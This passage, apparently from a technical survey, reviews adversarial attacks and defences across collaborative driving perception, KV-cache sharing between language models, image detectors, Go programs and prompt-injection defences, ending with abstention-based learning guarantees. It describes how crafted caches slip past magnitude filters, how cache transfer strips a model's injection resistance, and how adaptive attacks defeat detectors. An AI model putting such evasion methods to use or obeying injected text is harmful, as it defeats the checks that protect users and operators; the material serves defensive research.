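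If a share η of the collaborators are attackers and the car picks s at a time, the chance that a group contains no attacker is about (1 − η)^s. The chance of drawing at least one clean group in N attempts is then

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)^s]^N

For groups of five and 20% attackers, the car needs at most 12 attempts to reach a probability of 99%. If half of the collaborators were attackers, it would need 146. Each attempt requires running the fusion and detection steps again.

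ROBOSAC works without information about the attack's method or the size of the change, because it only compares results. However, it can't check reports about things that the car's own sensors can't detect, and such reports are the reason for collaborating. If an attack removes the pedestrian behind the lorry from the shared list of objects, that pedestrian is missing from the car's own list too, so the two lists agree. Wang and colleagues found that with ROBOSAC, the share of objects that HetPoison removed fell from 76% to 26% on HEAL and from 91% to 15% on STAMP, but the attack still removed 86% to 98% of the objects that only the collaborators could detect.

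Power grids have a similar problem, where a consistency check is useless if the attacker controls every reading relevant to a quantity. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) considers a harder case, in which the attacker has also altered the receiving car's own feature map, so the car has no trustworthy list to compare with.

*CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compares the feature maps directly, which is faster than repeating the detection. It subtracts each received map from the car's own. A classifier trained on genuine and false maps then uses the difference to predict whether the sender is malicious. CP-Guard+ processed a median of 70 frames per second, compared with 21 for ROBOSAC.

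The classifier detected larger changes more easily. It caught 82% of false maps when the attacker could change each number by up to 0.10, and 97% when the limit was 0.25, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. In simulated driving with one attacker and a limit of 0.25, AP averaged 25.2 without a defence, 62.2 with ROBOSAC and 71.9 with CP-Guard+. Without an attack, it averaged 79.9.

These results cover five standard attacks, all of which were in the training data. When Hu and colleagues left out the simplest gradient attack, which takes a single step, the classifier caught only 29% of that attack's examples at a limit of 0.10. They also say they didn't test changes designed to get past the classifier.

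### Half a metre at a time

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack designed for cars that do run such checks. The attacker shifts the apparent position of a real vehicle by up to half a metre per frame, always in the same direction, rather than creating or removing a vehicle. The victim's software tracks the vehicle across frames and predicts where it is going. A car staying in its lane can then appear to be moving into the victim's lane, so the victim brakes. The attacker can also make an approaching car appear to be moving away.

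In a driving simulator, the first version of the attack caused unnecessary braking in 75% of scenarios, and the second increased the risk of a collision in 40%. Existing defences detected fewer than 13% of the attacks.

The defences failed because they respond to large disagreements. One raises an alarm when the shared picture and the car's own sensors disagree about an area of more than about 2.7 square metres. A phantom car on an empty stretch of road easily exceeds that, but shifting a four-metre-long car half a metre sideways covers only 2 square metres of new ground. Another defence measures the total difference between feature maps. The attack changes about 50 of 140,000 grid positions, which hardly affects the total.

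Zhang and colleagues' own defence examines only the areas around objects that affect the car's next move. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks, with a false alarm rate of 5%. That rate is high for a system that makes decisions ten times a second. A car that ignored its collaborators at every alarm would lose much of the benefit of collaborating.

### What the size limit stands for

No person checks a feature map before the receiving car acts on it, but the papers keep a norm bound anyway, for different reasons.

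Tu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may be free to send any message, but argue that small changes may be the most dangerous because they are hard to detect. Li and colleagues also limit the change to keep it imperceptible. Hu and colleagues display altered and unaltered feature maps and say the difference is very hard to see with the naked eye, although the car drives without a person looking at the maps. In these papers, the limit on the change stands in for a hypothetical detector, and nobody based it on what a real detector would catch.

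Wang and colleagues use the bound mainly as a common scale for comparing attacks on systems whose features differ in size. Only Zhang and colleagues tie their bound to particular defences, by keeping the shift too small for existing checks to detect. This kind of bound is the most informative for a defender because it shows what an attacker can still do once a check is in place.

If the receiver does not check incoming signals, an attacker has little reason to limit the size of a perturbation and may not need much skill. When Wang and colleagues raised the perturbation bound ε from 1 to 1.5, random noise alone reduced average precision (AP) from 0.866 to 0.400 on HEAL and from 0.899 to 0.342 on STAMP.

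An attacker who wants one particular error may still prefer a moderate change. Zhang and colleagues tried to move a car's apparent position by multiplying the false features by a constant. Without this scaling, the honest vehicles' data kept the apparent position near the true one. Multiplying by 1.5 moved it close to the intended place, but multiplying by 2.5 or more made it less accurate again. The attacker's goal therefore limits the size of the change, as it does for malware that has to keep running.

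### Passing on what a model has read

Language models have a similar kind of internal signal. For each token of a text, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*. To produce the next token, the layer computes a third list, the *query* q, and compares it with the key k of each earlier token:

weight of token i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of a key. The layer then averages the values using these weights. Keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. Another copy of the same model can load the cache and continue as if it had processed the text itself.

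*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) studies a team of models that exchange signals people cannot read. Several specialists each receive part of the evidence for a question. Each sends a coordinator a short readable statement and its full KV cache. The cache also contains a few steps of reasoning that the specialist never puts into words. A verifier can check the statements but not the caches.

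Passing caches has advantages. On 65 questions, a team of small Qwen3-4B models gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time when they passed caches and 23.1% when they passed only text. The estimated time per question fell from 3.0 to 2.4 seconds, although the specialists had to transfer an average of 279 megabytes. With so few questions, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but caches also did better with a larger model and on a second test with 7,405 questions.

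### A size limit set by a machine

The researchers then altered only the entries for unspoken reasoning in one specialist's cache. They also tested a filter that measures the magnitude of each specialist's keys and rejects the largest if it is more than 1.25 times the group's median. In the table, exact match is the share of questions that the coordinator answered exactly right without the filter.

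| Change to one specialist's cache | Exact match | Filter rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.323 | – |
| Random replacement | 0.000 | 65 of 65 |
| All numbers multiplied by 8 | 0.000 | 65 of 65 |
| Random, but with normal magnitude | 0.354 | 0 of 65 |
| Chosen with gradients, normal magnitude | 0.077 | 0 of 65 |

The formula for the weights suggests why multiplying by eight is so harmful. Suppose an altered token has a score (the number inside the exponential) of 1 and an unaltered token has a score of 2. The altered token then gets 27% of the weight. If its key becomes eight times larger, its score rises to 8 and its weight to 99.8%. Its value is also eight times larger, so it far outweighs everything else the coordinator has received.

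The filter caught both crude attacks every time and rejected none of the 253 honest caches. After it removed the false cache, exact match returned to 0.338 for random replacement and 0.385 for multiplication. But Brito and Baquero chose the threshold after seeing the data, and the filter can reject only one specialist per question. Checking the readable statements worked much worse, because a specialist can send a plausible statement along with a ruined cache.

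This filter brings back a size limit, even though no person is watching. The attacker can send anything, but the coordinator uses only caches below a certain magnitude. The new limit is looser in one respect than the norm bound on images, which keeps an input close to a particular original, because the filter checks only overall size. For example, if an honest key were (3, 4), with magnitude 5, the filter would also accept (−3, −4) or (5, 0).

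Most caches of normal magnitude are harmless, as the random ones in the table show. Even reversing the sign of every number in the altered entries had little effect. But an attacker who knows the coordinator's weights can use the gradient to find a harmful one. This attack reduced exact match from 0.323 to 0.077, and from 0.470 to 0.160 on 100 questions from the second test. The filter never detected it in either case.

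The filter still made the attacker's job much harder. The attacker needed the coordinator's weights and a separate calculation for each question, whereas random numbers were enough to disable the team without the filter. When the researchers applied changes calculated for one question to another, exact match was 0.246, and a single change meant to work on all questions did no harm.

They also trained a more sophisticated detector that used more than magnitude. It rejected none of the 65 malicious caches when the attacker knew how it worked. Exact match was 0.092, slightly worse than the 0.108 achieved by discarding specialists at random.

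### A signature proves origin, not honesty

Brito and Baquero's preferred defence is to check that nobody has altered a cache on its way to the coordinator. They use HMAC-SHA256, a standard form of message authentication in which the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender computes a digest of the cache, a short string that in practice changes completely if even one number changes. It then uses the key to compute a tag from the digest, its own identity and readable statement, the session, and the model's name. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ.

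In tests on recorded data, the check accepted all 774 honest messages and rejected all 295 altered ones. A working implementation should get perfect scores, since the check compares exact values and doesn't have to judge whether a cache looks suspicious. The recordings contained only descriptions of the caches, not the full data, but in separate tests on real caches the check also detected a change to a single number. When the coordinator discarded a rejected cache and used the others, exact match was 0.338, about the same as without an attack.

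Message authentication works regardless of the size of the change, so it protects against an attacker with no norm bound. But it only protects the cache after an honest specialist has produced it. A compromised specialist has the secret key, so it can compute a false cache and attach a valid tag. All the attacks in the table assume a compromised specialist, so message authentication would have stopped none of them.

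Vehicles have the same problem. In the attacks described by Zhang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, the attacker can control a car that is a network member with a valid identity. The receiver can confirm which car sent a feature map and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the car's sensors produced it. A signature can still identify which car to exclude once someone has discovered the false data.

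### When another model does the reading

A KV cache can cause harm even if every component works as intended and nobody tampers with it. Different models have different keys and values, so one model can't normally use another's cache. Researchers have therefore built *mappers*, which translate one model's cache into another's format. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines the security of such transfers with a set of attacks called CHASM.

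One example is a coding assistant that has to fix a bug described on a web page. The main model is large, and its developers have trained it to ignore instructions hidden in outside text. To save money, it has a cheaper model read the page. The cheaper model passes its cache to the main model through a mapper, and the main model writes the code without processing the page itself.

The main model was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta trained to resist prompt injections. It receives outside text in a separate, marked part of its prompt and has learned not to follow instructions there. The researchers put eight variants of an instruction to print "Hacked!" into the outside text of 208 tasks. A much smaller Llama model without this training read the text for the main model. The table shows how often the answer began with "Hacked".

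| Model that read the text | Model that answered | Injections followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0.4% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% |
| Small Llama, through the worst mapper | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 44.2% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, no mapper | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 31.9% |

The last row shows that translation errors aren't the main cause. Meta-SecAlign-8B can use the ordinary Llama model's cache directly, because it is a modified version of the same model. With that cache, it kept its normal accuracy on general tests but lost nearly all of its resistance to injections. Its training seems to have mainly changed how it represents outside text, so the protection is missing when another model processes that text.

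Results varied with the mapper. Six of the other seven mappers gave rates between 12.5% and 29.7%. The seventh gave 1.9%, largely because the main model often refused the whole task. On a second test with more varied planted tasks, the rate rose from 2.1% to between 6.7% and 20.1%.

The attacker in these experiments only writes ordinary text on a web page, and doesn't need to know which models or mapper the system uses. Message authentication wouldn't help, since nobody has tampered with the cheaper model and its cache accurately records what it read. There is also no obvious reason a magnitude filter would reject the cache. Baser and colleagues also found that cache transfers can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, most consistently when the attacker controls the model that reads the request.

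### Repairing a transferred cache

Baser and colleagues propose HandoffGuard, a small network that corrects the cache before the main model uses it. They trained it so that the main model would give the same reply from the corrected cache as it would after reading the prompt itself. The training examples included caches from a reading model with its safety training removed. The correction adds 4% to 8% to the time the main model would need to read a long prompt.

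HandoffGuard was designed for harmful requests, and it reduced successful prompt injections mostly by making the main model refuse. One version lowered the share of injections the model followed from 29.6% to 10.0%, and the model refused 24% of the tasks that contained an injection. A stricter version lowered the share to zero, but the model refused 94% of those tasks and 18% of benign tasks. In a pipeline, this would replace many successful attacks with failed tasks, which is usually safer but gives an attacker an easy way to stop the work.

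The repair also depends on secrecy. An attacker who controlled the reading model and knew HandoffGuard's weights could retrain the reading model in 300 steps to get around it. An attacker who did the same training without access to HandoffGuard failed. Baser and colleagues conclude that the weights must stay private and that operators still have to authenticate the source of a cache.

They haven't tested a version trained specifically against prompt injections, or a mapper fitted to Meta-SecAlign-8B itself. The test without a mapper suggests that a better mapper alone wouldn't be enough. For now, the safer choice is to have the protected model read outside text itself. This loses the time savings that make cache transfer attractive. An earlier study found that a mapped cache could be ready 2.7 to 25 times faster than one the main model computed from the text.

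## Do detectors and adversarial training stop inputs of any kind?

HandoffGuard, the repair for transferred caches, stopped working once an attacker could train against it. Many other defences have the same weakness. A detector is meant to recognise hostile inputs so the system can reject them, while adversarial training is meant to make the model answer them correctly. Both can stop nearly every attack the defender already knows about, but neither has reliably stopped attackers who study the defence and look for new inputs.

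### Adding the detector to the search

A detector gives each input x a score D(x), which is higher for inputs that look more like attacks. The operator chooses a threshold t, and the system rejects any input that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more ordinary inputs.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker already has a loss ℓ(x) that falls as the model moves towards the wrong answer, and can simply add the detector's score to it:

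minimise ℓ(x) + c · max(D(x) − t, 0)

The added term is zero for any input that passes the detector, and c sets how heavily the search penalises inputs that don't. If the detector is a neural network, an attacker who knows its weights can compute its gradient as easily as the classifier's. Without a norm bound, the attack succeeds with any input that passes the detector and is misclassified.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used attacks of this kind to defeat ten detectors from seven recent papers. One of the detectors was a separate network trained to tell altered pictures from originals. On handwritten digits, it was 98% accurate when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then treated "adversarial" as an extra category next to the ten digits, with this score:

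score of the extra category = (D(x) + 1) × (highest digit score)

Here the threshold for D(x) is 0. If the highest digit score is 8 and D(x) is 0.5, the extra category has the highest score, 12, so the system rejects the picture. If D(x) is −0.5, the extra category scores 4 and the picture passes. An ordinary attack on this combined classifier therefore has to fool both networks, and it succeeded every time.

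With the detector in place, the attack had to change the pictures about 10% more. By this measure, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple pictures. On CIFAR-10, the digit detector had to reject 40% of ordinary photographs to catch 70% of attacks, even when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change can easily make it 10% larger, and the increase is only a small obstacle even for a norm-bounded attacker.

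### Is detection easier than classification?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that noticing something is wrong with a picture is closer in difficulty to working out what it originally showed than it seems. Suppose a detector labels an original picture correctly and, for every altered version within a distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr shows how to turn this detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and correctly labels every version within ε/2.

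The classifier runs the detector on the altered picture and, if the detector gives a label, returns that label. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts and returns the detector's label for that one.

The search always finds something, because the original picture is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Anything else the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

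The proof does not account for computing time. Searching every picture within ε/2 is practically impossible for a neural network, so the proof doesn't turn a fast detector into a fast classifier. Tramèr argues that the result still matters because the construction needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. A surprising claim about a detector therefore implies an equally surprising claim about a classifier.

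Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% accuracy against changes of up to 2.9 (measured as straight-line distance). That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier had only 30% at that distance. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks.

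The theorem doesn't directly cover an attacker without a norm bound, because the proof needs a distance and a limit on it. The paper on one of the 14 detectors set that limit too high, above the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker could then replace a 3 with a genuine 5, and the definition would count the label "5" as a mistake. For inputs of any kind, somebody has to decide what each input shows.

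### Birds and bicycles

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which people would make that decision. The task was deliberately simple. Defenders would submit a model that takes any picture and answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would get the model's code and weights, and could submit any picture they liked.

An attacker could beat a model with a single picture that every human judge considered an obvious bird but the model confidently labelled a bicycle, or the reverse. The model could abstain on any picture from an attacker without penalty, but it had to label 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, so that defenders couldn't submit a model that always abstained. The first model to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

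Before the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that moved and rotated the picture. According to the *unrestricted adversarial examples* page on GitHub, one Google Brain network classified 98.8% of ordinary pictures correctly but as few as 2.5% under attack, even though it could abstain on a fifth of the pictures.

The full contest was to begin once someone solved the warm-up. According to a copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, last updated in April 2020, the organisers were checking a claimed solution and preparing the launch. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* listing dates the last change to the project's code to September 2020, so the full contest apparently never started.

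Even a model that won the contest might not have been safe in a pipeline. Attackers could use any method, but the judges would have rejected any picture that wasn't clearly a bird or a bicycle, so a model could call television static a bird without losing. In a pipeline, that mistake could trigger an action.

### Training needs a list of attacks

Adversarial training has the same difficulty with labels. It trains a model on the most harmful altered versions of each picture, so the developer must find those versions and label them correctly. With a small norm bound, the original's label usually still applies. Without a bound, the altered versions could include every possible picture, and reusing the original's label would train the model to give that label to all of them, including pictures of other things.

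Developers therefore train a model on particular kinds of attack and hope that it will also resist others. This can fail, as it did with the networks retrained on fooling images, which had learned the style of one generator.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how far the benefits of adversarial training extend. They trained 48 image classifiers against eight kinds of attack and tested them on kinds the classifiers hadn't been trained on, such as artificial fog, snow, warping and altered JPEG compression. A score of 100 means a model does as well as the best one trained against the attack being tested. The table shows results for models trained on norm-bounded changes, with the cap given in brightness levels out of 255.

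| Cap during training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Score on norm-bounded attacks | Average score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on small changes also helped against the other attacks. But raising the cap on the size of those changes from 4 to 16 increased the score on norm-bounded attacks by 17 points and lowered the average score on the other attacks by about 5. A developer who looked only at the norm-bounded score would have chosen the model that was worse against the other attacks.

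A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, has 19 attacks, eight of which make up its main test. Under those eight, an ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier labelled an average of 1.6% of pictures correctly. Adversarial training that capped the change to each pixel at 8/255 raised this to 10.0%, and training that capped the total change instead raised it to 13.9%.

ConvNeXt-V2-large, a larger network trained on more pictures but without adversarial training, reached 19.2% accuracy against unfamiliar attacks, although norm-bounded attacks reduced its accuracy to zero. General improvements in image recognition can therefore help against unfamiliar attacks. But even the best model in the comparison classified less than 28% of the pictures correctly, and these attacks were still limited in strength so that the pictures stayed recognisable.

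### An opponent who may make any legal move

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. An opponent may make any legal move, so attacks have no norm bound. The rules determine the winner, so nobody has to label the results. The best Go programs are far stronger than any person, so the game is a good test of whether strong systems can resist attack.

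Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't inspect the weights.

The researchers' first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This opponent won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until doing so was safe, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

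Another opponent, trained against the repaired program, exploited a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often rated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. This opponent won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for it to play far above human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

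Amateurs can beat the opponent at Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

KataGo's developers responded with adversarial training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attack won none of 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacking program further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

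In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program around a transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that Go programs normally use. The table includes the earlier result for May 2023.

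| Defended program | Wins for the original attack | Wins for a newly trained attack | Positions searched per move, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | – | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | a few per cent | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer program | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

All the new attacks in the table still used rings of stones, with differences that a human player would find minor. The training had prepared the programs for particular rings, but not for rings in general. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that made the December 2023 version give away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

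The defences did increase the computing power needed for attacks. Against the program trained for nine rounds, one new opponent won 81% of games at 512 positions per move, after using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. At 4,096 positions, it won only 4%. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, so Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. But in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence.

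### Language models

An attacker has even more freedom against a language model than in Go, because almost any text is a valid input. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are requests written to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates.

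The team chose an attack to suit each defence. Some attacks used reinforcement learning or a search in which a language model proposed changes to the text. The team also ran a competition with over 500 human participants. The table shows the success rates of automated attacks on some of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | over 95% |
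| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 95% |

Fixed attacks from a standard test succeeded only 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, the training method behind the protected model in the cache-transfer experiments. Automated attacks against MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how it worked and 95% of the time with that knowledge. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

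The attacker received the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider often wouldn't have. But many successful attack texts read like ordinary office instructions, and a detector strict enough to reject them would also reject a lot of legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Across several defences for a small model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences which work on one benchmark often fail on others.

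The newest models resist more attacks, but not all. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the most robust model and the strongest attacker. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest number of queries tested.

A simple check outside the model sometimes does better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways to stop a model from revealing secrets. An adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. Ordinary code that checked each answer before sending it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This works when a program can recognise a forbidden output, but in the purchasing example a program can't tell an undeserved score of 10 from a deserved one by looking at the output.

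### Can researchers measure progress without a bound?

A defence's true failure rate is its failure rate against the best possible attack. Testing measures only its failure rate against attacks that somebody has tried, so the true rate may be higher. For small changes to pictures, strong automatic attacks and sometimes mathematical proofs help narrow this gap. In a position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap for language models is so large that nobody can reliably tell whether defences are improving.

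They give several reasons. A norm bound makes results comparable because every researcher defends against the same set of attacks, but attacks on language models have no such limit. Automatic searches over text are weak enough that people often find better attacks themselves. Success can also be hard to define, and the judge models that often decide it are unreliable. Companies change their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

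How safe a defended model looks depends on which attack the tester uses. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injections, reports an adaptive attack that succeeded too rarely to learn anything. The paper does not count this in the defence's favour, because a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, an attack from an existing toolkit broke 2 of 80 test cases, while the researchers' own attack broke 6 with at most 25 queries.

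Rando and colleagues also discuss several objections, including that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones, so we should expect slow and untidy progress. They accept that studying real attacks is valuable when the danger is clear, but think scientific progress also needs smaller, well-defined problems. They add that researchers who can't solve these have little hope of solving larger ones.

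Another objection is that language models have an easier task than image classifiers in one respect. A classifier has to recognise a cat in some pictures and not in others, but a language model could refuse every request to explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. A blanket refusal also helps less with graders and purchasing systems, because a high score is sometimes the right answer.

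Others point out that newer models are harder to attack and that layers of safeguards already protect users. Rando and colleagues agree that typical attacks may succeed less often, but see little improvement against the strongest ones. They also warn that complicated, secret safeguards are hard for outsiders to test.

Their criticism applies less to prompt injections with a concrete goal, because a test can check without a judge model whether an agent sent a forbidden email. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes such tests for defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker in these tests knows the rules that the defences enforce.

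Researchers can also measure the resources an attack takes, even when its size has no limit. They reported computing power for the Go experiments and the number of queries for the test of Gemini 4 Argon. These figures are useful to a pipeline's operator because an attacker who wants to make money won't spend more on an attack than it brings in. But they describe only the most efficient attack found so far, and a better search method can suddenly lower them without any change to the defended system.

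## What can be guaranteed if a system may refuse to answer?

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but only if the model may abstain (refuse to answer). *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first such proof for a broad range of classifiers. It allows for an attacker who has no norm bound and knows everything about the model. The drawbacks are that the model refuses some ordinary inputs and has to see many inputs before it answers any.

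### One error, a thousand times

No guarantee is possible for a model that must always answer, because its training data may contain no information about the right answer to an unfamiliar input. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a lung-scan classifier trained before 2019, whose training data included no scans showing COVID-19.

Abstention alone isn't enough either. Suppose a model refuses anything that looks strange and gets 99.9% of ordinary inputs right. An attacker who finds an ordinary input it gets wrong can submit that input repeatedly, and the model will be wrong every time. Improving the model makes the first error harder to find, but doesn't stop the attacker from reusing it.

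A thousand copies of the same input are suspicious as a group, even if each one looks normal. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the system examine a whole batch of unlabeled inputs before it decides which to refuse.

### An interval on a line

The simplest example is a rule that answers "yes" for numbers between two unknown limits and "no" for all others. Suppose the training examples are "yes" for 4, 5 and 6 and "no" for 2 and 9. Everything from 4 to 6 must be "yes", and everything up to 2 or from 9 upwards must be "no". One limit lies between 2 and 4, and the other between 6 and 9. A model that refuses inputs in those two gaps never makes an error, whatever the attacker sends.

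A guarantee is harder to give if every training example is a "no", as when the developer of a detector has no examples of the thing it should detect. The "yes" interval then contains no training examples, so it could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples or beyond the outermost ones. Refusing every input in a gap would mean refusing almost everything. If the model always answers "no" instead, an attacker who knows the interval can fill the batch with numbers from it.

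The model can solve this problem by counting the batch's test inputs in each gap. It refuses to answer in any gap that has more than k, and answers "no" everywhere else. The true interval lies in a single gap, so the model makes at most k errors. It also refuses few ordinary inputs, because a gap without training examples probably contains few of them. If 1% of ordinary inputs fell in a particular range, the chance that none of 1,000 training examples landed there would be about 0.004%.

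### Errors on hostile data, refusals on normal data

Goldwasser and colleagues call the general problem PQ learning. P is the distribution of normal inputs, which supplies the training data, and Q is the distribution of inputs that the model receives in use, which can be anything. The learner gets n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which to answer. If f is the true rule, two rates measure the result:

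rejection rate on normal data = probability that an input x from P is outside S

error rate on hostile data = probability that an input x from Q is inside S and h(x) ≠ f(x)

A PQ learner must keep the sum of these rates below a chosen ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every true rule in a fixed class C. Either rate alone is easy to keep at zero by answering everything or refusing everything.

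A version of the guarantee also provably holds against a stronger attacker, who sees the trained classifier and a batch of normal inputs and can replace as many of them as they like. The learner chooses S only after these replacements, but the attacker can work out in advance which S any batch would produce.

### How Rejectron works

Their algorithm, Rejectron, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier h that labels every training example correctly.
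2. Consider all the rules in C that agree with h on every training example. Find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs that the algorithm has not yet rejected.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer the inputs that remain.

The true rule f is always one of the candidates in step 2, because it belongs to C and agrees with h on the training examples. When the algorithm stops, no candidate, including f, disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch. So h makes errors on at most that share, even though the algorithm never identifies f.

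This protects against a single error repeated many times. If h is wrong about an input that appears 1,000 times in a batch of 10,000, then f disagrees with h on 10% of the batch. With ε at 1%, the algorithm can't stop until it has rejected that input, and it rejects all the copies at once.

The algorithm keeps most normal inputs because it never rejects a training example, and normal inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. With so few rounds and a limited class of rules, the algorithm is unlikely to reject a region that contains many normal inputs but none of the n training examples.

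Ordinary training software can carry out step 2. The developer gives the test inputs the opposite of h's labels and includes each training example n + 1 times with h's label. Getting one training example wrong then adds more errors than getting every test input wrong, so the rule with the fewest errors is the one the algorithm needs. The proof assumes that training finds the best rule in the class. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee this, and finding the best rule is computationally intractable even for some simple classes.

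### The price in data

The guarantee depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Intervals have d = 2 because they can label two numbers in all four ways but can't label three numbers "yes", "no", "yes" in order.

In ordinary learning, where test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, the error rate shrinks in proportion to d/n. Rejectron's two rates shrink more slowly, in proportion to √(d/n). With d = 2 and n = 10,000, Rejectron's rates are about 0.014, compared with 0.0002 for ordinary learning, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rejectron would need 50 million examples to reach 0.0002. With the constants included, the theorem for the stronger attacker guarantees that both rates are at most 7.6%, with 99% probability.

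The square root comes from a trade-off between errors and rejections. A smaller ε allows fewer errors but more rounds, and the rejection rate on normal data grows to about d/(nε). The error limit ε equals this rejection rate when ε = √(d/n). An operator who is more concerned about errors than refusals could choose ε = 0.002 in the same example and accept a rejection rate of about 10%.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can improve on this square root. The size of the batch matters as much as the amount of training data. With d = 2 and 100 test inputs, the limit is around 14%, however many training examples there are. For a large neural network, d can exceed n, and then the bound gives no guarantee.

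### When no rule is perfect

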